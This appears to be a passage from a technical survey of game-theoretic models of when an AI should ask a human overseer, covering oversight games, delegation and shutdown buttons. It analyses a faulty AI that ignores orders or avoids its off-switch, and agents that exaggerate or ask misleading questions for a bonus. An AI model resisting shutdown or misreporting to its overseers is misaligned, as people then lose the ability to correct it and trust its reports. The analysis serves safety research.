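The myopic operator has a correct prior but overlooks a piece of evidence, so she would do better if she knew what to infer from the AI's question. The driver's beliefs, however, are wrong from the start and don't change in this model, so the AI can only work around them. That helps her only because the model assumes the AI is right about the road. If the fast lanes were as dangerous as she thinks, making overrides less attractive would keep her in a lane she was right to want to leave.

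## What repeated decisions teach the human

An operator who ignores the robot's questions still sees her stacks topple. To study what she learns from this, Tong repeats the game with both types fixed at the start, so an unsound shelf stays unsound and a cautious operator stays cautious. Suppose the shelf is unsound, but the operator's belief q is still below q*, the threshold above which even a myopic operator would stop a retrieval.

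In the warehouse, the human learns enough from one round. An accident proves that the shelf is unsound. One time in ten, she sees only a normal pick followed by some instability, which is twice as likely with an unsound shelf as with a sound one. Even that mild sign raises q from 0.30 to 0.46, above the q* of 0.34. She loses 840 on average in learning this, but she needs to learn it only once. In most jobs, a single outcome is much weaker evidence about the AI.

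### Learning from outcomes

Each outcome multiplies the odds that the AI's proposals are harmful by how much likelier that outcome is from a harmful AI than from a harmless one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so her belief moves up or down by a step after each outcome. If the AI really is harmful, the average step is

$$\eta=\sum_o P(o\mid\text{harmful})\,\log\frac{P(o\mid\text{harmful})}{P(o\mid\text{harmless})}.$$

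This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is positive whenever the two kinds of AI produce outcomes at different rates. Let L be the amount her log-odds must rise to get from her starting belief to q*, M the most a single outcome can raise them, and τ the number of rounds until her belief passes q*.

When she first passes q*, her steps add up to more than L. They can't exceed L + M, because she was still at or below q* one step earlier. A result called Wald's identity states that the average total of the steps equals the average number of rounds times the average step, or η E[τ]. Dividing by η gives Tong's bounds:

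$$\frac{L}{\eta}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\tau]\;\le\;\frac{L+M}{\eta}.$$

The bounds hold only if both kinds of AI can produce every outcome. The warehouse example doesn't meet this condition because a toppled stack rules out a sound shelf, which makes the step infinite.

In an invented example, a good outcome is worth +100 and a bad one −500. Bad outcomes occur in 30% of rounds if the AI's proposals are harmful and in 10% if they aren't. The average payoff is 70 − 150 = −80 from a harmful AI and 90 − 50 = +40 from a harmless one. With no oversight cost, q* is 40/120, or 1/3.

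Suppose the human starts at q = 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. She has to reach odds of 1 to 2, so L = log 4.5 ≈ 1.50. A bad outcome triples the odds (M = log 3 ≈ 1.10), and a good one multiplies them by 7/9. The average step is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.154, so she needs between 9.8 and 16.9 rounds on average, with an average loss of 80 per round. Summing over the possible sequences gives an exact average of just under 13 rounds, but the number varies a lot. She has about a 35% chance of passing q* within four rounds and about a one in six chance of needing more than twenty.

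Small changes to the case make a large difference.

| Bad outcomes if harmful / if harmless | Worth of a bad outcome | Average payoff if harmful / if harmless | Average rounds needed | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30% / 10%** | −500 | −80 / +40 | 10 to 17 | 780 to 1,360 |
| **20% / 10%** | −500 | −20 / +40 | 65 to 81 | 1,300 to 1,610 |
| **0.3% / 0.1%** | −59,900 | −80 / +40 | 1,160 to 2,010 | 93,000 to 160,000 |

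The AI in the second row does a quarter as much harm per round as the AI in the first, but it probably causes a larger total loss because the human takes so much longer to notice. The last row has the same average payoffs and q* as the first and differs only in how rare the bad outcome is, so watching outcomes is a poor defence against rare disasters.

Once she passes q*, a harmful AI that thinks she is likely enough to be cautious will start asking, and she will stop what it proposes. If the AI is harmless, there is about a one in seven chance that a run of bad luck also takes her past 1/3. That does no damage in this model, because a harmless AI carries on without asking and she can't interrupt it.

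### Asking before anyone listens

The AI can instead ask even though the human will approve anyway. Tong assumes that the human decides whether to oversee at the start of each round, before she knows whether the AI has asked, and works out what the question meant only afterwards. If she knows that the AI asks only about harmful proposals, one question raises q to 1 from the next round onwards.

Let γ be the *discount factor*, meaning that a payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now. Tong compares a harmful-type AI that asks in every round with one that never asks. The ask cost arises in every round, and a payment of 1 in every round for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ). The benefit starts one round late. From then on, a cautious human avoids the harm h and bears the oversight cost. Asking is better if

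$$\frac{\gamma\,b\,(h-c_{\text{ov}})-c_{\text{ask}}}{1-\gamma}>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b>\frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{\gamma\,(h-c_{\text{ov}})}=\frac{b^*}{\gamma}.$$

This is the one-round threshold b* divided by γ. In the warehouse it is 0.125 when γ = 0.95, barely above b*, and 0.24 when γ = 0.5. An AI that gives weight to the future should accept the wasted first question for its benefit in later rounds.

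But neither rule in this comparison is the best available. The AI that asks never stops asking a tolerant operator, even though she keeps approving. It could do better by using her second answer. By then she knows that the shelf is unsound, so if she approves, she must be tolerant, and the AI can stop asking. With γ = 0.95, this change would make asking worthwhile in the warehouse whenever b is above about 0.014. The threshold b*/γ therefore overstates by a factor of nine how likely a cautious operator has to be for asking to be worthwhile.

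The comparison also leaves out an AI that acts without asking until bad outcomes have convinced the human, and only then starts to ask. Tong leaves open whether this is generally better than asking from the start, but each policy is better in one of two cases. In the invented case, with b = 0.5, an ask cost of 10 and γ = 0.95, asking from the start is worth 560 more than never asking, while waiting for outcomes is worth only about 370 more. In the warehouse, waiting is better because the first retrieval goes ahead whether or not the robot asks, and its outcome is enough to convince the operator, so asking first wastes 100.

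This kind of investment also depends on an unusual human who disregards a question when it arrives but understands it perfectly a round later. Someone who reads the robot's log at the end of a shift might fit that description, but an operator whose screen hides the questions, or who has never been told what they mean, can learn only from outcomes.

### When every proposal is new

Both routes work because the AI's type persists. A broken bracket stays broken, and a coding agent that always overlooks the same kind of fault will overlook it again next week. But the race condition in the login module is specific to one rewrite, and the agent's next proposal may concern something else.

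This example uses the same invented payoffs, but each proposal is now harmful with probability 0.10, independently of the others. A human who approves everything will see bad outcomes in 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12% of rounds. From a long enough record, she can correctly infer that one proposal in ten is harmful. Because that is below 1/3, she keeps approving. With b = 0.5 and an ask cost of 10, the pair loses 3 per round relative to the joint optimum for as long as they work together. Experience corrects the myopic rule only if the base rate is above q*.

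A question the human ignores no longer helps in the way Tong describes, because the proposal has already gone ahead. A human who keeps records could still learn what the AI's questions mean. If the AI asks about every harmful proposal and she approves them all, 30% of those proposals go badly, compared with 10% of the rest. Suppose she starts out 10% confident that the AI asks only about harmful proposals and 90% confident that it asks at random. The same bounds, applied to the proposals it asks about, imply that she needs 10 to 18 questions on average before she should begin to stop those proposals. Since only one proposal in ten prompts a question, that takes 100 to 180 rounds. The AI would lose a total of 100 to 180 on questions that change nothing, and the pair would then gain 3 a round.

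Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, ask how hard it is for two learners to find rules that work well together. In each round, the machine receives new private information and makes a recommendation. The human combines it with private information of her own and chooses an action, and both receive the same reward. Each has a list of candidate rules hidden from the other, a condition Bordt and von Luxburg call *opacity*. The machine has no information about what she would have done after a different recommendation, and she doesn't know which recommendations it rejected.

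They measure *regret*, the amount by which the pair's total reward falls short of what the best pair of rules would have earned. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of candidate rules for the machine and the human, K the number of actions and T the number of rounds. If the two shared all their information and knew each other's rules, they could keep the expected regret to

$$\sqrt{2TK\ln(N_1N_2)}.$$

With either private information or opacity, the worst-case regret over T rounds is at least a constant times √(T N₁), where N₁ is the number of candidate rules the machine has. This holds even if the human never changes her rule. The machine in effect has to try its rules one by one, so to guarantee a given average regret per round, a machine with 1,000 candidate rules would need about 100 times as many rounds as one with 10. When both learners know everything, they can use one round's result to judge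 many rules at once, so the regret expression for that case depends on N₁ only through its logarithm.

The human can come close to this limit by telling the machine which rule to follow in each round and learning from the results. Bordt and von Luxburg compare this with how developers often build a few candidate systems and test which works best with people. For high-stakes work, they suggest doing the trial and error in controlled studies before deployment.

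Learning is much faster if the machine has only a few possible recommendations and the advantage of one machine rule over another doesn't depend on the human's rule. The second condition holds, for example, if a fixed procedure assigns each case to either the human or the machine. It also holds if the human never changes how she responds, but a machine with many possible recommendations may then still have to try its rules one by one. The warehouse robot has only two options, so it meets the first condition, but it doesn't meet the second. Asking about unsound shelves is better than never asking only if cautious operators stop those retrievals, so the robot can't rank its rules until it knows how the operators will respond.

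These results describe ideal reasoners, and people would generally do no better. Still, doctors who receive computer alerts about cardiac arrest have reported learning over time how to interpret them. An AI could also try to shape what people learn. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), an algorithm that shares the human's goal chooses which features of a problem she uses for her predictions, and therefore which ones she learns about.

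### When a correction hides the outcome

So far the human has approved everything and seen the results. If she stops a proposal, she doesn't find out what it would have done. In Tong's model, too, a stopped proposal produces no outcome.

*Is your machine better than you?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) studies a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy. She wants to know whether the machine judges better than she does. But she learns whether it was right only if she goes ahead with the biopsy, and she updates her belief only on those cases.

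An example with invented numbers shows how this misleads her. A better machine recommends action in 90% of cases that need it and 10% of those that don't. For a worse machine, the rates are 60% and 30%. If she follows the machine, 100 cases turn out as follows.

| | Needed action, and got it | Got action needlessly | Needed action, but she never finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better machine, 10 cases need action** | 9 | 9 | 1 |
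| **Worse machine, 10 cases need action** | 6 | 27 | 4 |
| **Better machine, 70 cases need action** | 63 | 3 | 7 |
| **Worse machine, 70 cases need action** | 42 | 9 | 28 |

Each success multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each needless action divides them by 3. In the top row, nine successes and nine needless actions reduce the odds by a factor of 512, although the machine is doing exactly what a better machine should. She starts to overrule it and act on her own judgement, so she also checks cases in which the machine advised against acting. Its record then looks good again, her belief recovers, and she goes back to following it. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle repeats forever if cases that need action are rare enough (below about 23% with these numbers).

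In the bottom row, the 42 successes outweigh the nine needless actions, and the odds that the machine is better rise more than a thousandfold. The 28 cases the machine missed would have shown that it is worse, but nobody checked them. When cases that need action are common, a doctor with a worse machine may therefore become certain that it is better. But an early run of errors can lead her to rely on her own judgement, and then she sees enough to reach the right conclusion.

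ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) points out that a doctor who keeps overruling a good machine may do so because she can't learn how good it is, not because she dislikes machines. Mistrust can even help her, since giving extra weight to the machine's errors can keep her from trusting a worse machine. In the bottom row, counting each needless action about 1.8 times would be enough. With too much extra weight, however, she would also reject a better machine.

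A more reliable remedy is to use the cases that nobody checked. When 10 cases in 100 need action, the better machine recommends action 18 times and the worse one 33 times, so infrequent recommendations are evidence that the machine is the better one. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a supervisor who takes this into account always eventually learns which machine she has. In the top row, giving the unchecked cases about 40% of their proper weight would be enough. But she has to know how often each kind of machine would recommend action, which is a lot to expect of someone supervising a new system.

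She could also find out what would have happened if she had let the actions she stopped go ahead. Suppose the warehouse robot's sensor deteriorates and it begins asking about sound shelves. A cautious operator who stops every retrieval it asks about will see no accidents, whether or not the shelves are sound. Letting some retrievals through would reveal the fault, at an average loss of 840 for each shelf that was unsound. Sending someone to inspect the shelf after a stopped retrieval would also reveal the fault, without risking an accident. Similarly, an engineer could run a rejected code change on a test copy of the system.

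## When costs and payoffs are not shared

So far, a question has lowered the robot's payoff and the operator's by the same amount. In practice, a developer chooses how heavily to penalise an agent for asking, and the penalty may not match the trouble a question causes. The supervisor may also have too little incentive to check the agent's work if someone else suffers most of the damage from its mistakes.

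### The wrong price for a question

Tong's threshold b* assumes a shared payoff, but we can recalculate it without one. Suppose a question costs the operator 100, the robot counts only 10 of this, and both count the full harm of 840. The robot then asks about an unsound shelf once b, the probability that its operator is cautious, exceeds 10/840, or about 0.012, instead of 0.12. At b = 0.05, a question prevents an average loss of 42, so it leaves the operator 58 worse off on average, but the robot counts it as a gain of 32.

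If the developer instead sets the penalty at 400, the robot asks too rarely. At b = 0.3 it doesn't ask, even though a question would cost 100 and prevent an average loss of 252.

| The robot counts a question as | It asks once b exceeds | Largest average loss per unsound shelf |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.012 | 90 |
| **100 (the true cost)** | 0.12 | 0 |
| **400** | 0.48 | 300 |
| **800** | 0.95 | 700 |

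The last column is the difference between the cost the robot counts and the true cost. At the robot's threshold, the harm it expects to prevent equals the cost it counts, so its mistake is largest there. Asking too much can therefore lose at most 100 per unsound shelf, while asking too little can lose up to 740. A designer who doesn't know the true cost should set the penalty too low rather than too high.

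This advice is weaker if the robot only suspects that the shelf is unsound. With b = 0.5, the robot asks when it is at least 50% sure that the shelf is unsound if it counts the full 100, and when it is at least about 35% sure if it counts 10. A cautious operator should still stop those retrievals, but the shelf will more often turn out to have been sound. People also tire of being asked, and Overman and Bayati warn in a plain-language summary of their paper that a human will stop giving useful responses if the AI asks too often. If the operator starts approving everything, the loss from asking too much also includes the harm her corrections would have prevented, so it is no longer limited to 100.

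An agent can undercount the cost of a question, even if its developer has measured that cost correctly for a single agent, because the question can also delay other agents' work. Suppose two agents in Wang and colleagues' model share a manager who is available half the time. Both need an answer before they can finish, and each period of delay costs 4 on one task and 1 on the other. The manager should answer the urgent question first, so the other task waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 2. Wang and colleagues find that agents tend to ask too often and search too little under a policy that ignores such delays.

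Another of their examples shows what happens when the fee for asking a question is too high. An agent can search old records for a missing fact at a cost of 0.1 per search, and each period of delay costs 1. If the fee is 1.5 or less, the agent asks at once. With a fee of 8, it asks only after three failed searches, and with a fee of 60, only after six, although the sixth has only about a 2% chance of success. Those searches are sensible if the fee reflects a real burden on the human, but they mostly waste time if it is only a penalty that a developer chose.

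### A supervisor who bears only part of the harm

Now suppose that the robot counts everything correctly and that examining a retrieval takes the operator effort worth 100. She bears only a share of any harm, and the rest falls on the company or its customers. When the robot asks, she knows that the shelf is unsound. She will stop the retrieval only if her share of the 840 exceeds 100, which means bearing at least 12% of the harm.

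If she bears 10% of the loss, she loses 84 by approving the retrieval and 100 by examining it, so she approves. Stopping it would have left everyone together better off by 740. A robot that expects her to approve has no reason to ask. From outside, she seems to be following the myopic rule, but she understands the question, so explaining it more clearly won't change her answer. Paying her just over 16 extra per examination would change it, as would a tool that reduced the effort of examining to below 84.

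Even when the supervisor bears a large share of the harm, the size of that share matters if a question leaves her unsure whether the shelf is sound. Suppose she keeps the full benefit of 430 from a sound retrieval. If she also bears all of the harm, she should stop a retrieval when the probability that the shelf is unsound exceeds 0.42, as before. If she bears half, this threshold rises to 0.62. A supervisor who takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for successful retrievals stops a retrieval once the probability exceeds 0.12, so a robot that shares the company's goals will have good reason to avoid asking her.

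### When acting alone can't hurt the human

Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game (first published in October 2025, revised in 2026) lets the human and the AI have different payoffs. It is a *Markov game*, in which the current state and both sides' choices determine the rewards and the next state at each of many steps. Their main theorem gives conditions under which an AI that gains by acting instead of asking can't make the human worse off.

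The first condition is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single function, Φ, tracks every gain that either side can make by changing only its own rule. If the AI raises its long-run payoff by 5 in this way, Φ rises by 5, and the same is true for the human. We can then write each side's payoff V as

$$V_{AI}=\Phi(\pi_{AI},\pi_H)+U_{AI}(\pi_H),\qquad V_H=\Phi(\pi_{AI},\pi_H)+U_H(\pi_{AI}),$$

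where π_AI and π_H are the two rules. Each U is a remainder that depends only on the other side's rule. A shared payoff is the simplest case, with Φ equal to that payoff and both remainders equal to zero. Potential games are convenient for learning, because two learners who each improve their own payoff both push Φ upwards and so approach an equilibrium.

The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that the human's remainder U_H must not fall when the AI switches from asking to acting in some state. For example, this rules out a supervisor who earns a fee for each question.

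For the proof, suppose the AI switches from asking to acting in one state and its payoff does not fall. The human's rule hasn't changed, so U_AI hasn't either, and Φ can't have fallen. Her payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U_H. The change in U_H is not negative by assumption, so she is no worse off. The same holds for a series of such switches, provided each one benefits the AI.

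The warehouse example shows what the ask-burden assumption requires. Suppose the robot and the operator agree about everything except the cost of a question, which the robot counts as c and the operator as 100. In one round, this is a potential game. The operator's remainder is c − 100 if the robot asks and 0 if it acts, so the assumption holds only when c is at most 100. The theorem therefore applies if the robot's penalty for asking is no higher than the true cost.

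With a penalty of 400 and b = 0.3, the conclusion fails because the robot gains 148 by staying silent while the operator loses 152. With a penalty of 10, the conclusion holds, but the robot may still ask the operator needless questions because the theorem covers only switches from asking to acting.

The potential condition is restrictive because, in a single round, it requires the correction to be worth the same to the AI and the human. One can check this by starting with the AI acting and the human trusting, then changing one choice at a time.

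1. The AI switches to asking and loses its ask cost.
2. The human switches to overseeing and gains what the correction is worth to her.
3. The AI switches back to acting. It recovers its ask cost and gives up what the correction was worth to it.
4. The human switches back to trusting, and nothing changes.

Φ has now returned to its starting value, so the gains must add up to zero, which requires the two values to be equal. The human and the AI may therefore assign different costs to a question, but they must assign the same value to stopping a bad retrieval. The theorem does not cover an operator who bears a tenth of the harm, or a robot that earns a reward for each completed retrieval. Even an examination cost that only the human bears would break the condition if it arose only when the AI asked. Overman and Bayati avoid this problem by applying the oversight cost whenever the human chooses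 to oversee, even if the AI acts.

They also describe *strict shutdown*, in which the two payoffs differ. The human's only correction is to switch the AI off, she alone bears the ask cost, and the proposal is worth at least as much to her as to the AI. They present this as another potential game, but by the argument above, a single round is a potential game only if the proposal is worth the same to both.

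The theorem's conclusion still holds here, for a simpler reason. The AI is assumed never to value a proposal more than the human does. If it gains by avoiding shutdown, it must value its proposal above zero, so the human does too, and she also gains when the proposal goes ahead. The assumption is doubtful for an agent whose developer rewards it for finishing tasks.

### When rewards are only partly shared

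Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result that doesn't need either condition. Suppose each side's reward at every step is a shared part plus a private part no larger than κ in either direction. If the AI gains by switching from asking to acting, the human can lose at most

$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount factor. A private part of κ per step adds up to at most κ/(1 − γ) over time. The proof compares two rules for each of two sides, so this error can enter four times.

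The bound is very loose when future rewards count heavily. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is 40. The penalty for a safety violation in the paper's gridworld experiment is 50, so a change could hurt the human almost as much as a violation and still satisfy the guarantee. Limiting her possible loss to 1 would require private parts no larger than 0.0025, a fortieth of the penalty for asking a question in that experiment.

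Another of their results applies when the two sides' long-run payoffs never differ by more than δ. In that case, if the AI gains more than 2δ by acting, the human benefits too. If the AI gains 2δ or less, the result gives no assurance.

### Learning when to ask

In their experiments, Overman and Bayati mostly use a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. They prove that, among the pairs of rules that never take an unsafe action, the pair with the lowest oversight cost is stable, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its rule alone if the new pair must also be safe.

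A simulated agent first learned to cross a grid of 10 by 12 squares. Its policy was then frozen, and lava was put in three places along its usual route. A second learner played the AI and decided at each step whether to act or ask, while a third played the human and decided whether to trust or oversee. If the AI asked and the "human" oversaw, the system made a random move that didn't enter the lava. The "human" could therefore prevent immediate danger without knowing the way to the goal. Entering lava lowered the shared reward by 50, while asking and overseeing each lowered it by 0.1.

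The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training iterations. Both learners started by intervening at about half of all steps and ended at 28%. However, they were trained and tested on the same map, and they could learn about lava from the penalty only by entering it. An agent that can do irreversible damage can't safely learn this way outside a simulation.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 PM, but she doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a short sequence of safe and risky steps. Overman and Bayati trained on 114 scenarios, tested on the other 30, and repeated the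 training ten times.

A language model plays the human in this experiment. Both players start from the same model and then receive separate additional training. The table shows how often they intervened.

| | Start of training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **AI asks at risky steps** | about 85% | 99.4% |
| **"Human" oversees at risky steps** | about 85% | 99.8% |
| **AI asks at safe steps** | 40–50% | 3.9% |
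| **"Human" oversees at safe steps** | 40–50% | 2.7% |

After training, at most about 0.8% of risky steps went ahead unchecked. But the models already intervened in most risky steps before training, so the larger change was that they stopped intervening in safe ones. Results at safe steps varied between runs, and in one of the ten the AI still asked at 19% of them.

This selectivity depends on the costs, which Overman and Bayati chose so that neither always asking nor never asking would be worthwhile. Asking and overseeing each cost 3. In the smart-lock task, never asking yields an average of −32 and always asking about −18. The paper reports about +21 for asking only at the two risky steps, but this seems to leave out the cost of the questions and the oversight. With that cost included, the result is between +10 and +13, still easily the best of the three.

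A real supervisor would have a harder job than the model playing that role. Both models read the same description of each step, and in the smart-lock task they read in the description of one risky step that the user gave no end time. When the AI asks and the other model oversees, the simulation moves to a safe outcome automatically, so the overseeing model never has to work out the right correction. It also doesn't get tired or impatient. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would respond well when asked, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

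An appendix returns to the gridworld with unequal costs. The AI alone loses 0.05 for each question, the human alone loses 0.5 for overseeing, and both still lose 50 for a violation. After training, the AI asked at about 40% of steps, the human oversaw at about 32%, and there were no violations. The human must therefore have let the AI proceed without oversight after at least a fifth of its questions. She lost nothing for those questions in this experiment, but a real person would have had to read them.

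Overman and Bayati attribute the gap between the two rates to the tenfold difference in cost. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the human oversaw slightly more often than in the original experiment, where overseeing cost a fifth as much. The result is much better than their theory guarantees. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, equal to the penalty for four violations. A tighter calculation from the actual costs gives (0.05 + 0.5)/0.01 = 55, which is still more than the penalty for one violation. The learners probably did well because even the largest private cost was a hundredth of the penalty they shared.

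### An AI with the wrong goal

Carey considers a much larger disagreement, in which a programming error gives the AI the opposite view of what is harmful. At each step the human gives an order, and the AI decides whether to follow it. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to her, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has a 90% chance of having the correct reward function, except that it doesn't know which of the two values the risky action has. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead.

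A faulty AI always prefers the risky action, whatever she orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In one case out of twenty, the AI is faulty and the action is really worth −50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other case yields more than 2, so the average is negative no matter what she orders. If the AI were never faulty, the pair would average 1.5. They break even when the chance of a fault is about 6%.

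Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the AI chooses the risky route but before the loss occurs. Whether this helps depends on how the AI treats the button.

| Arrangement | What the faulty AI does | The human's best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI decides whether to obey** | Ignores the order | Negative |
| **The AI has to obey** | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
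| **The AI has to obey but can avoid the button** | Avoids it | Negative |
| **Shutting down earns the AI a large reward** | Shuts down | 0 |

In the last row she gets nothing because an AI with the correct reward function also shuts down to collect the reward. *Utility indifference* instead gives the AI a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would have expected from continuing. In the version Carey tests, the faulty AI accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward. If avoiding the button would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because the AI can use the button's parts for something else, the AI avoids it and the human's average payoff is negative again.

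This seems to contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original off-switch game, but the two make different assumptions. In the original game, the AI knows that its estimate of the human's utility may be wrong, whereas Carey's AI has no doubt about the part that is wrong. Even a little doubt could give it reason to obey. Suppose the faulty AI expects a mistaken shutdown order one time in 200. If its reward function is right, continuing is worth 28 on average. If the function's sign is wrong, an order to shut down almost certainly means that continuing is worth −50. The AI should obey once it thinks the chance of a sign error is above about 0.6%.

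The main disagreement is over whether designers can give an AI the right doubts in advance. Carey argues that they would have to make it uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable, so they would need approximations and would have to implement them without a serious bug. Designers can easily allow for a sign error once someone has thought of it, but a shutdown button is meant for errors they didn't anticipate.

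Milli and colleagues' test for a bad model, which checks the robot's predictions against the human's first orders, has the same limitation. Carey imagines an AI that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the bad action every time, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that overrides the rest of the system. Even if the AI's goals are wrong, it should have no reason to remove or ignore the module and some small reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. The module would also have to stop the AI before the loss occurs. The human in Carey's game can intervene between the faulty AI's choice and the loss, but the warehouse operator has no such chance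 when the robot acts without asking.

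## When one side gains by misreporting

Carey's faulty AI causes harm by ignoring orders. An AI whose reward differs from the human's can also cause harm earlier, through what it chooses to ask about. In the warehouse example, the robot's question proves that the shelf is unsound only because a robot with a sound shelf gains nothing by asking.

Suppose the developer counts every stopped retrieval as an accident avoided and gives the robot a bonus of 700 for each, on top of the shared payoff. If cautious operators stop whatever the robot asks about, it gains by asking about sound shelves too. With b = 0.5, it loses an average of 215 in lost retrievals and 100 for the question, but receives an average bonus of 350. But if it asked about every shelf, the operator would learn nothing from a question, and at q = 0.30 she should approve. The robot would then receive no bonus and have no reason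 to ask about sound shelves.

In the only equilibrium with any questions, the robot asks about every unsound shelf and about 84% of the sound ones. If it asked about any more sound shelves, a question would no longer be strong enough evidence to change a cautious operator's decision. She stops about 74% of the retrievals it asks about, but she would do just as well to approve them all. The questions therefore gain her nothing, and they lower her payoff by about 89 a round compared with a robot that never asks.

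### How much a biased message can convey

Words can convey more than a bare question, but a conflict of interest also limits what they can convey. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

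Suppose a coding agent knows how much testing a rewrite needs. This amount, x, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (ten days), with every value equally likely. The executive chooses the amount of testing, y, and loses (y − x)². The agent's developer penalises it for faults but not for delays, so the agent prefers slightly more testing than the executive does and loses (y − x − d)². The number d is the agent's *bias*, here 0.1, or one day. Both sides know d.

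The executive can't take an exact figure at face value. If she did, an agent whose rewrite needed six days would say seven. If she subtracted a day from every figure, the agent would say eight.

A vague message can survive because the agent can exaggerate only by a large jump. Suppose it says either "a little" or "a lot", with the dividing line at five days. She then tests for 2.5 days or 7.5 days, the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent whose rewrite needs 4.5 days wants 5.5, which is closer to 7.5 than to 2.5, so it says "a lot" and the line doesn't hold. The line has to be where the agent is indifferent between the two messages, which means that the amount it wants there is halfway between her two responses. With dividing lines x₀ = 0, x₁, …, x_N = 1, this condition is

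$$x_i+d=\frac12\left[\frac{x_{i-1}+x_i}{2}+\frac{x_i+x_{i+1}}{2}\right],$$

which rearranges to

$$x_{i+1}-x_i=(x_i-x_{i-1})+4d.$$

Each range must therefore be 4d longer than the one below it. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the same condition with the bias on the receiver's side, so the ranges shrink instead. With d = 0.1 the difference is 0.4, and two ranges that add up to 1 must have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but only 1 is available. So at most two messages are possible, split at 0.3. The agent can credibly say "under three days" or "over three days", and the executive tests for 1.5 or 6.5 days. In general, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)d is less than 1.

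The agent also does worse because of this. Its average loss is about 0.041, but if it had to report the exact truth, the executive would follow the report and the agent would lose only 0.01. Both sides would therefore gain from a way to verify the agent's reports. Without one, even communication with two messages may fail, because there is always another equilibrium in which the agent's messages carry no information and the executive ignores them.

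### Letting the informed side decide

The executive could instead let the agent choose the amount of testing. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating the decision is better than relying on messages as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uninformed side's uncertainty.

If the agent decides, it always tests for one day too long, and she loses 0.1² = 0.01. If she decides on its messages, her average squared error within a range of length L is L²/12. With ranges of 0.3 and 0.7, her loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The same calculation for other biases gives:

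| Bias | Most messages possible | Loss from relying on messages | Loss from letting the agent decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.02** | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 |
| **0.05** | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| **0.10** | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| **0.20** | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| **0.27** | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| **0.30** | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

A single possible message conveys nothing. With N messages, the loss from relying on them is

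$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{(N^2-1)\,d^2}{3},$$

which is larger than d² whenever N is at least 2. So if messages convey anything at all, letting the agent decide is better. Messages stop working at a bias of 0.25, and the ranking changes only at 1/√12, or about 0.29, where the agent's choices become worse than a guess of five days every time.

In this setting, letting the AI act is better for the executive than requiring it to ask for every bias below 0.29. Above that, she should decide alone, and asking still doesn't help. She can improve on full delegation by capping the AI's choice. A nine-day limit lowers her loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087 because it stops the AI from overshooting on the longest jobs.

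A veto is closer to human oversight in the earlier models. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the uninformed side worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) disputes the claim that delegation beats a veto, arguing that the claim fails in a reasonable model of the two. A veto can do harm because an agent that expects a refusal may change what it proposes. That can't happen in Tong's model, where the proposal doesn't depend on what the AI privately knows.

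### When the human also knows something

The executive in the testing example has no private information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that Dessein's ranking assumes this, among other things, and that messages can work better than delegation when the assumption doesn't hold.

Suppose a rewrite is worth anything from −10 to +10 to the executive, with all values equally likely, and the agent knows the value. A bonus for completed work makes the agent value each rewrite at 2 more than she does. Half the time she has a customer demonstration the next day, which makes any rewrite worth 5 less to both of them. Only she knows whether she has one.

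An agent that can't consult her has to allow for an average reduction of 2.5, so it goes ahead only with rewrites worth more than 0.5, and her average payoff is 1.31. If the agent can ask, it does best to go ahead with rewrites worth more than 3, ask about those worth between −2 and 3, and drop the rest. When it asks, she should approve unless she has a demonstration. Her average payoff rises to 1.46, close to the 1.56 she would get if she knew everything and decided herself.

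The agent's bias still leads it to go ahead with some rewrites she would rather stop. If the bonus were worth more than 2.5, the average rewrite the agent asked about would be harmful even without a demonstration, so she should refuse, and this arrangement would break down. But with a moderate bias, asking beats acting alone because each side has information to add. If there were never a demonstration, she would follow the agent's recommendation, and it would make no difference who formally decided.

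### Who decides and who stays informed

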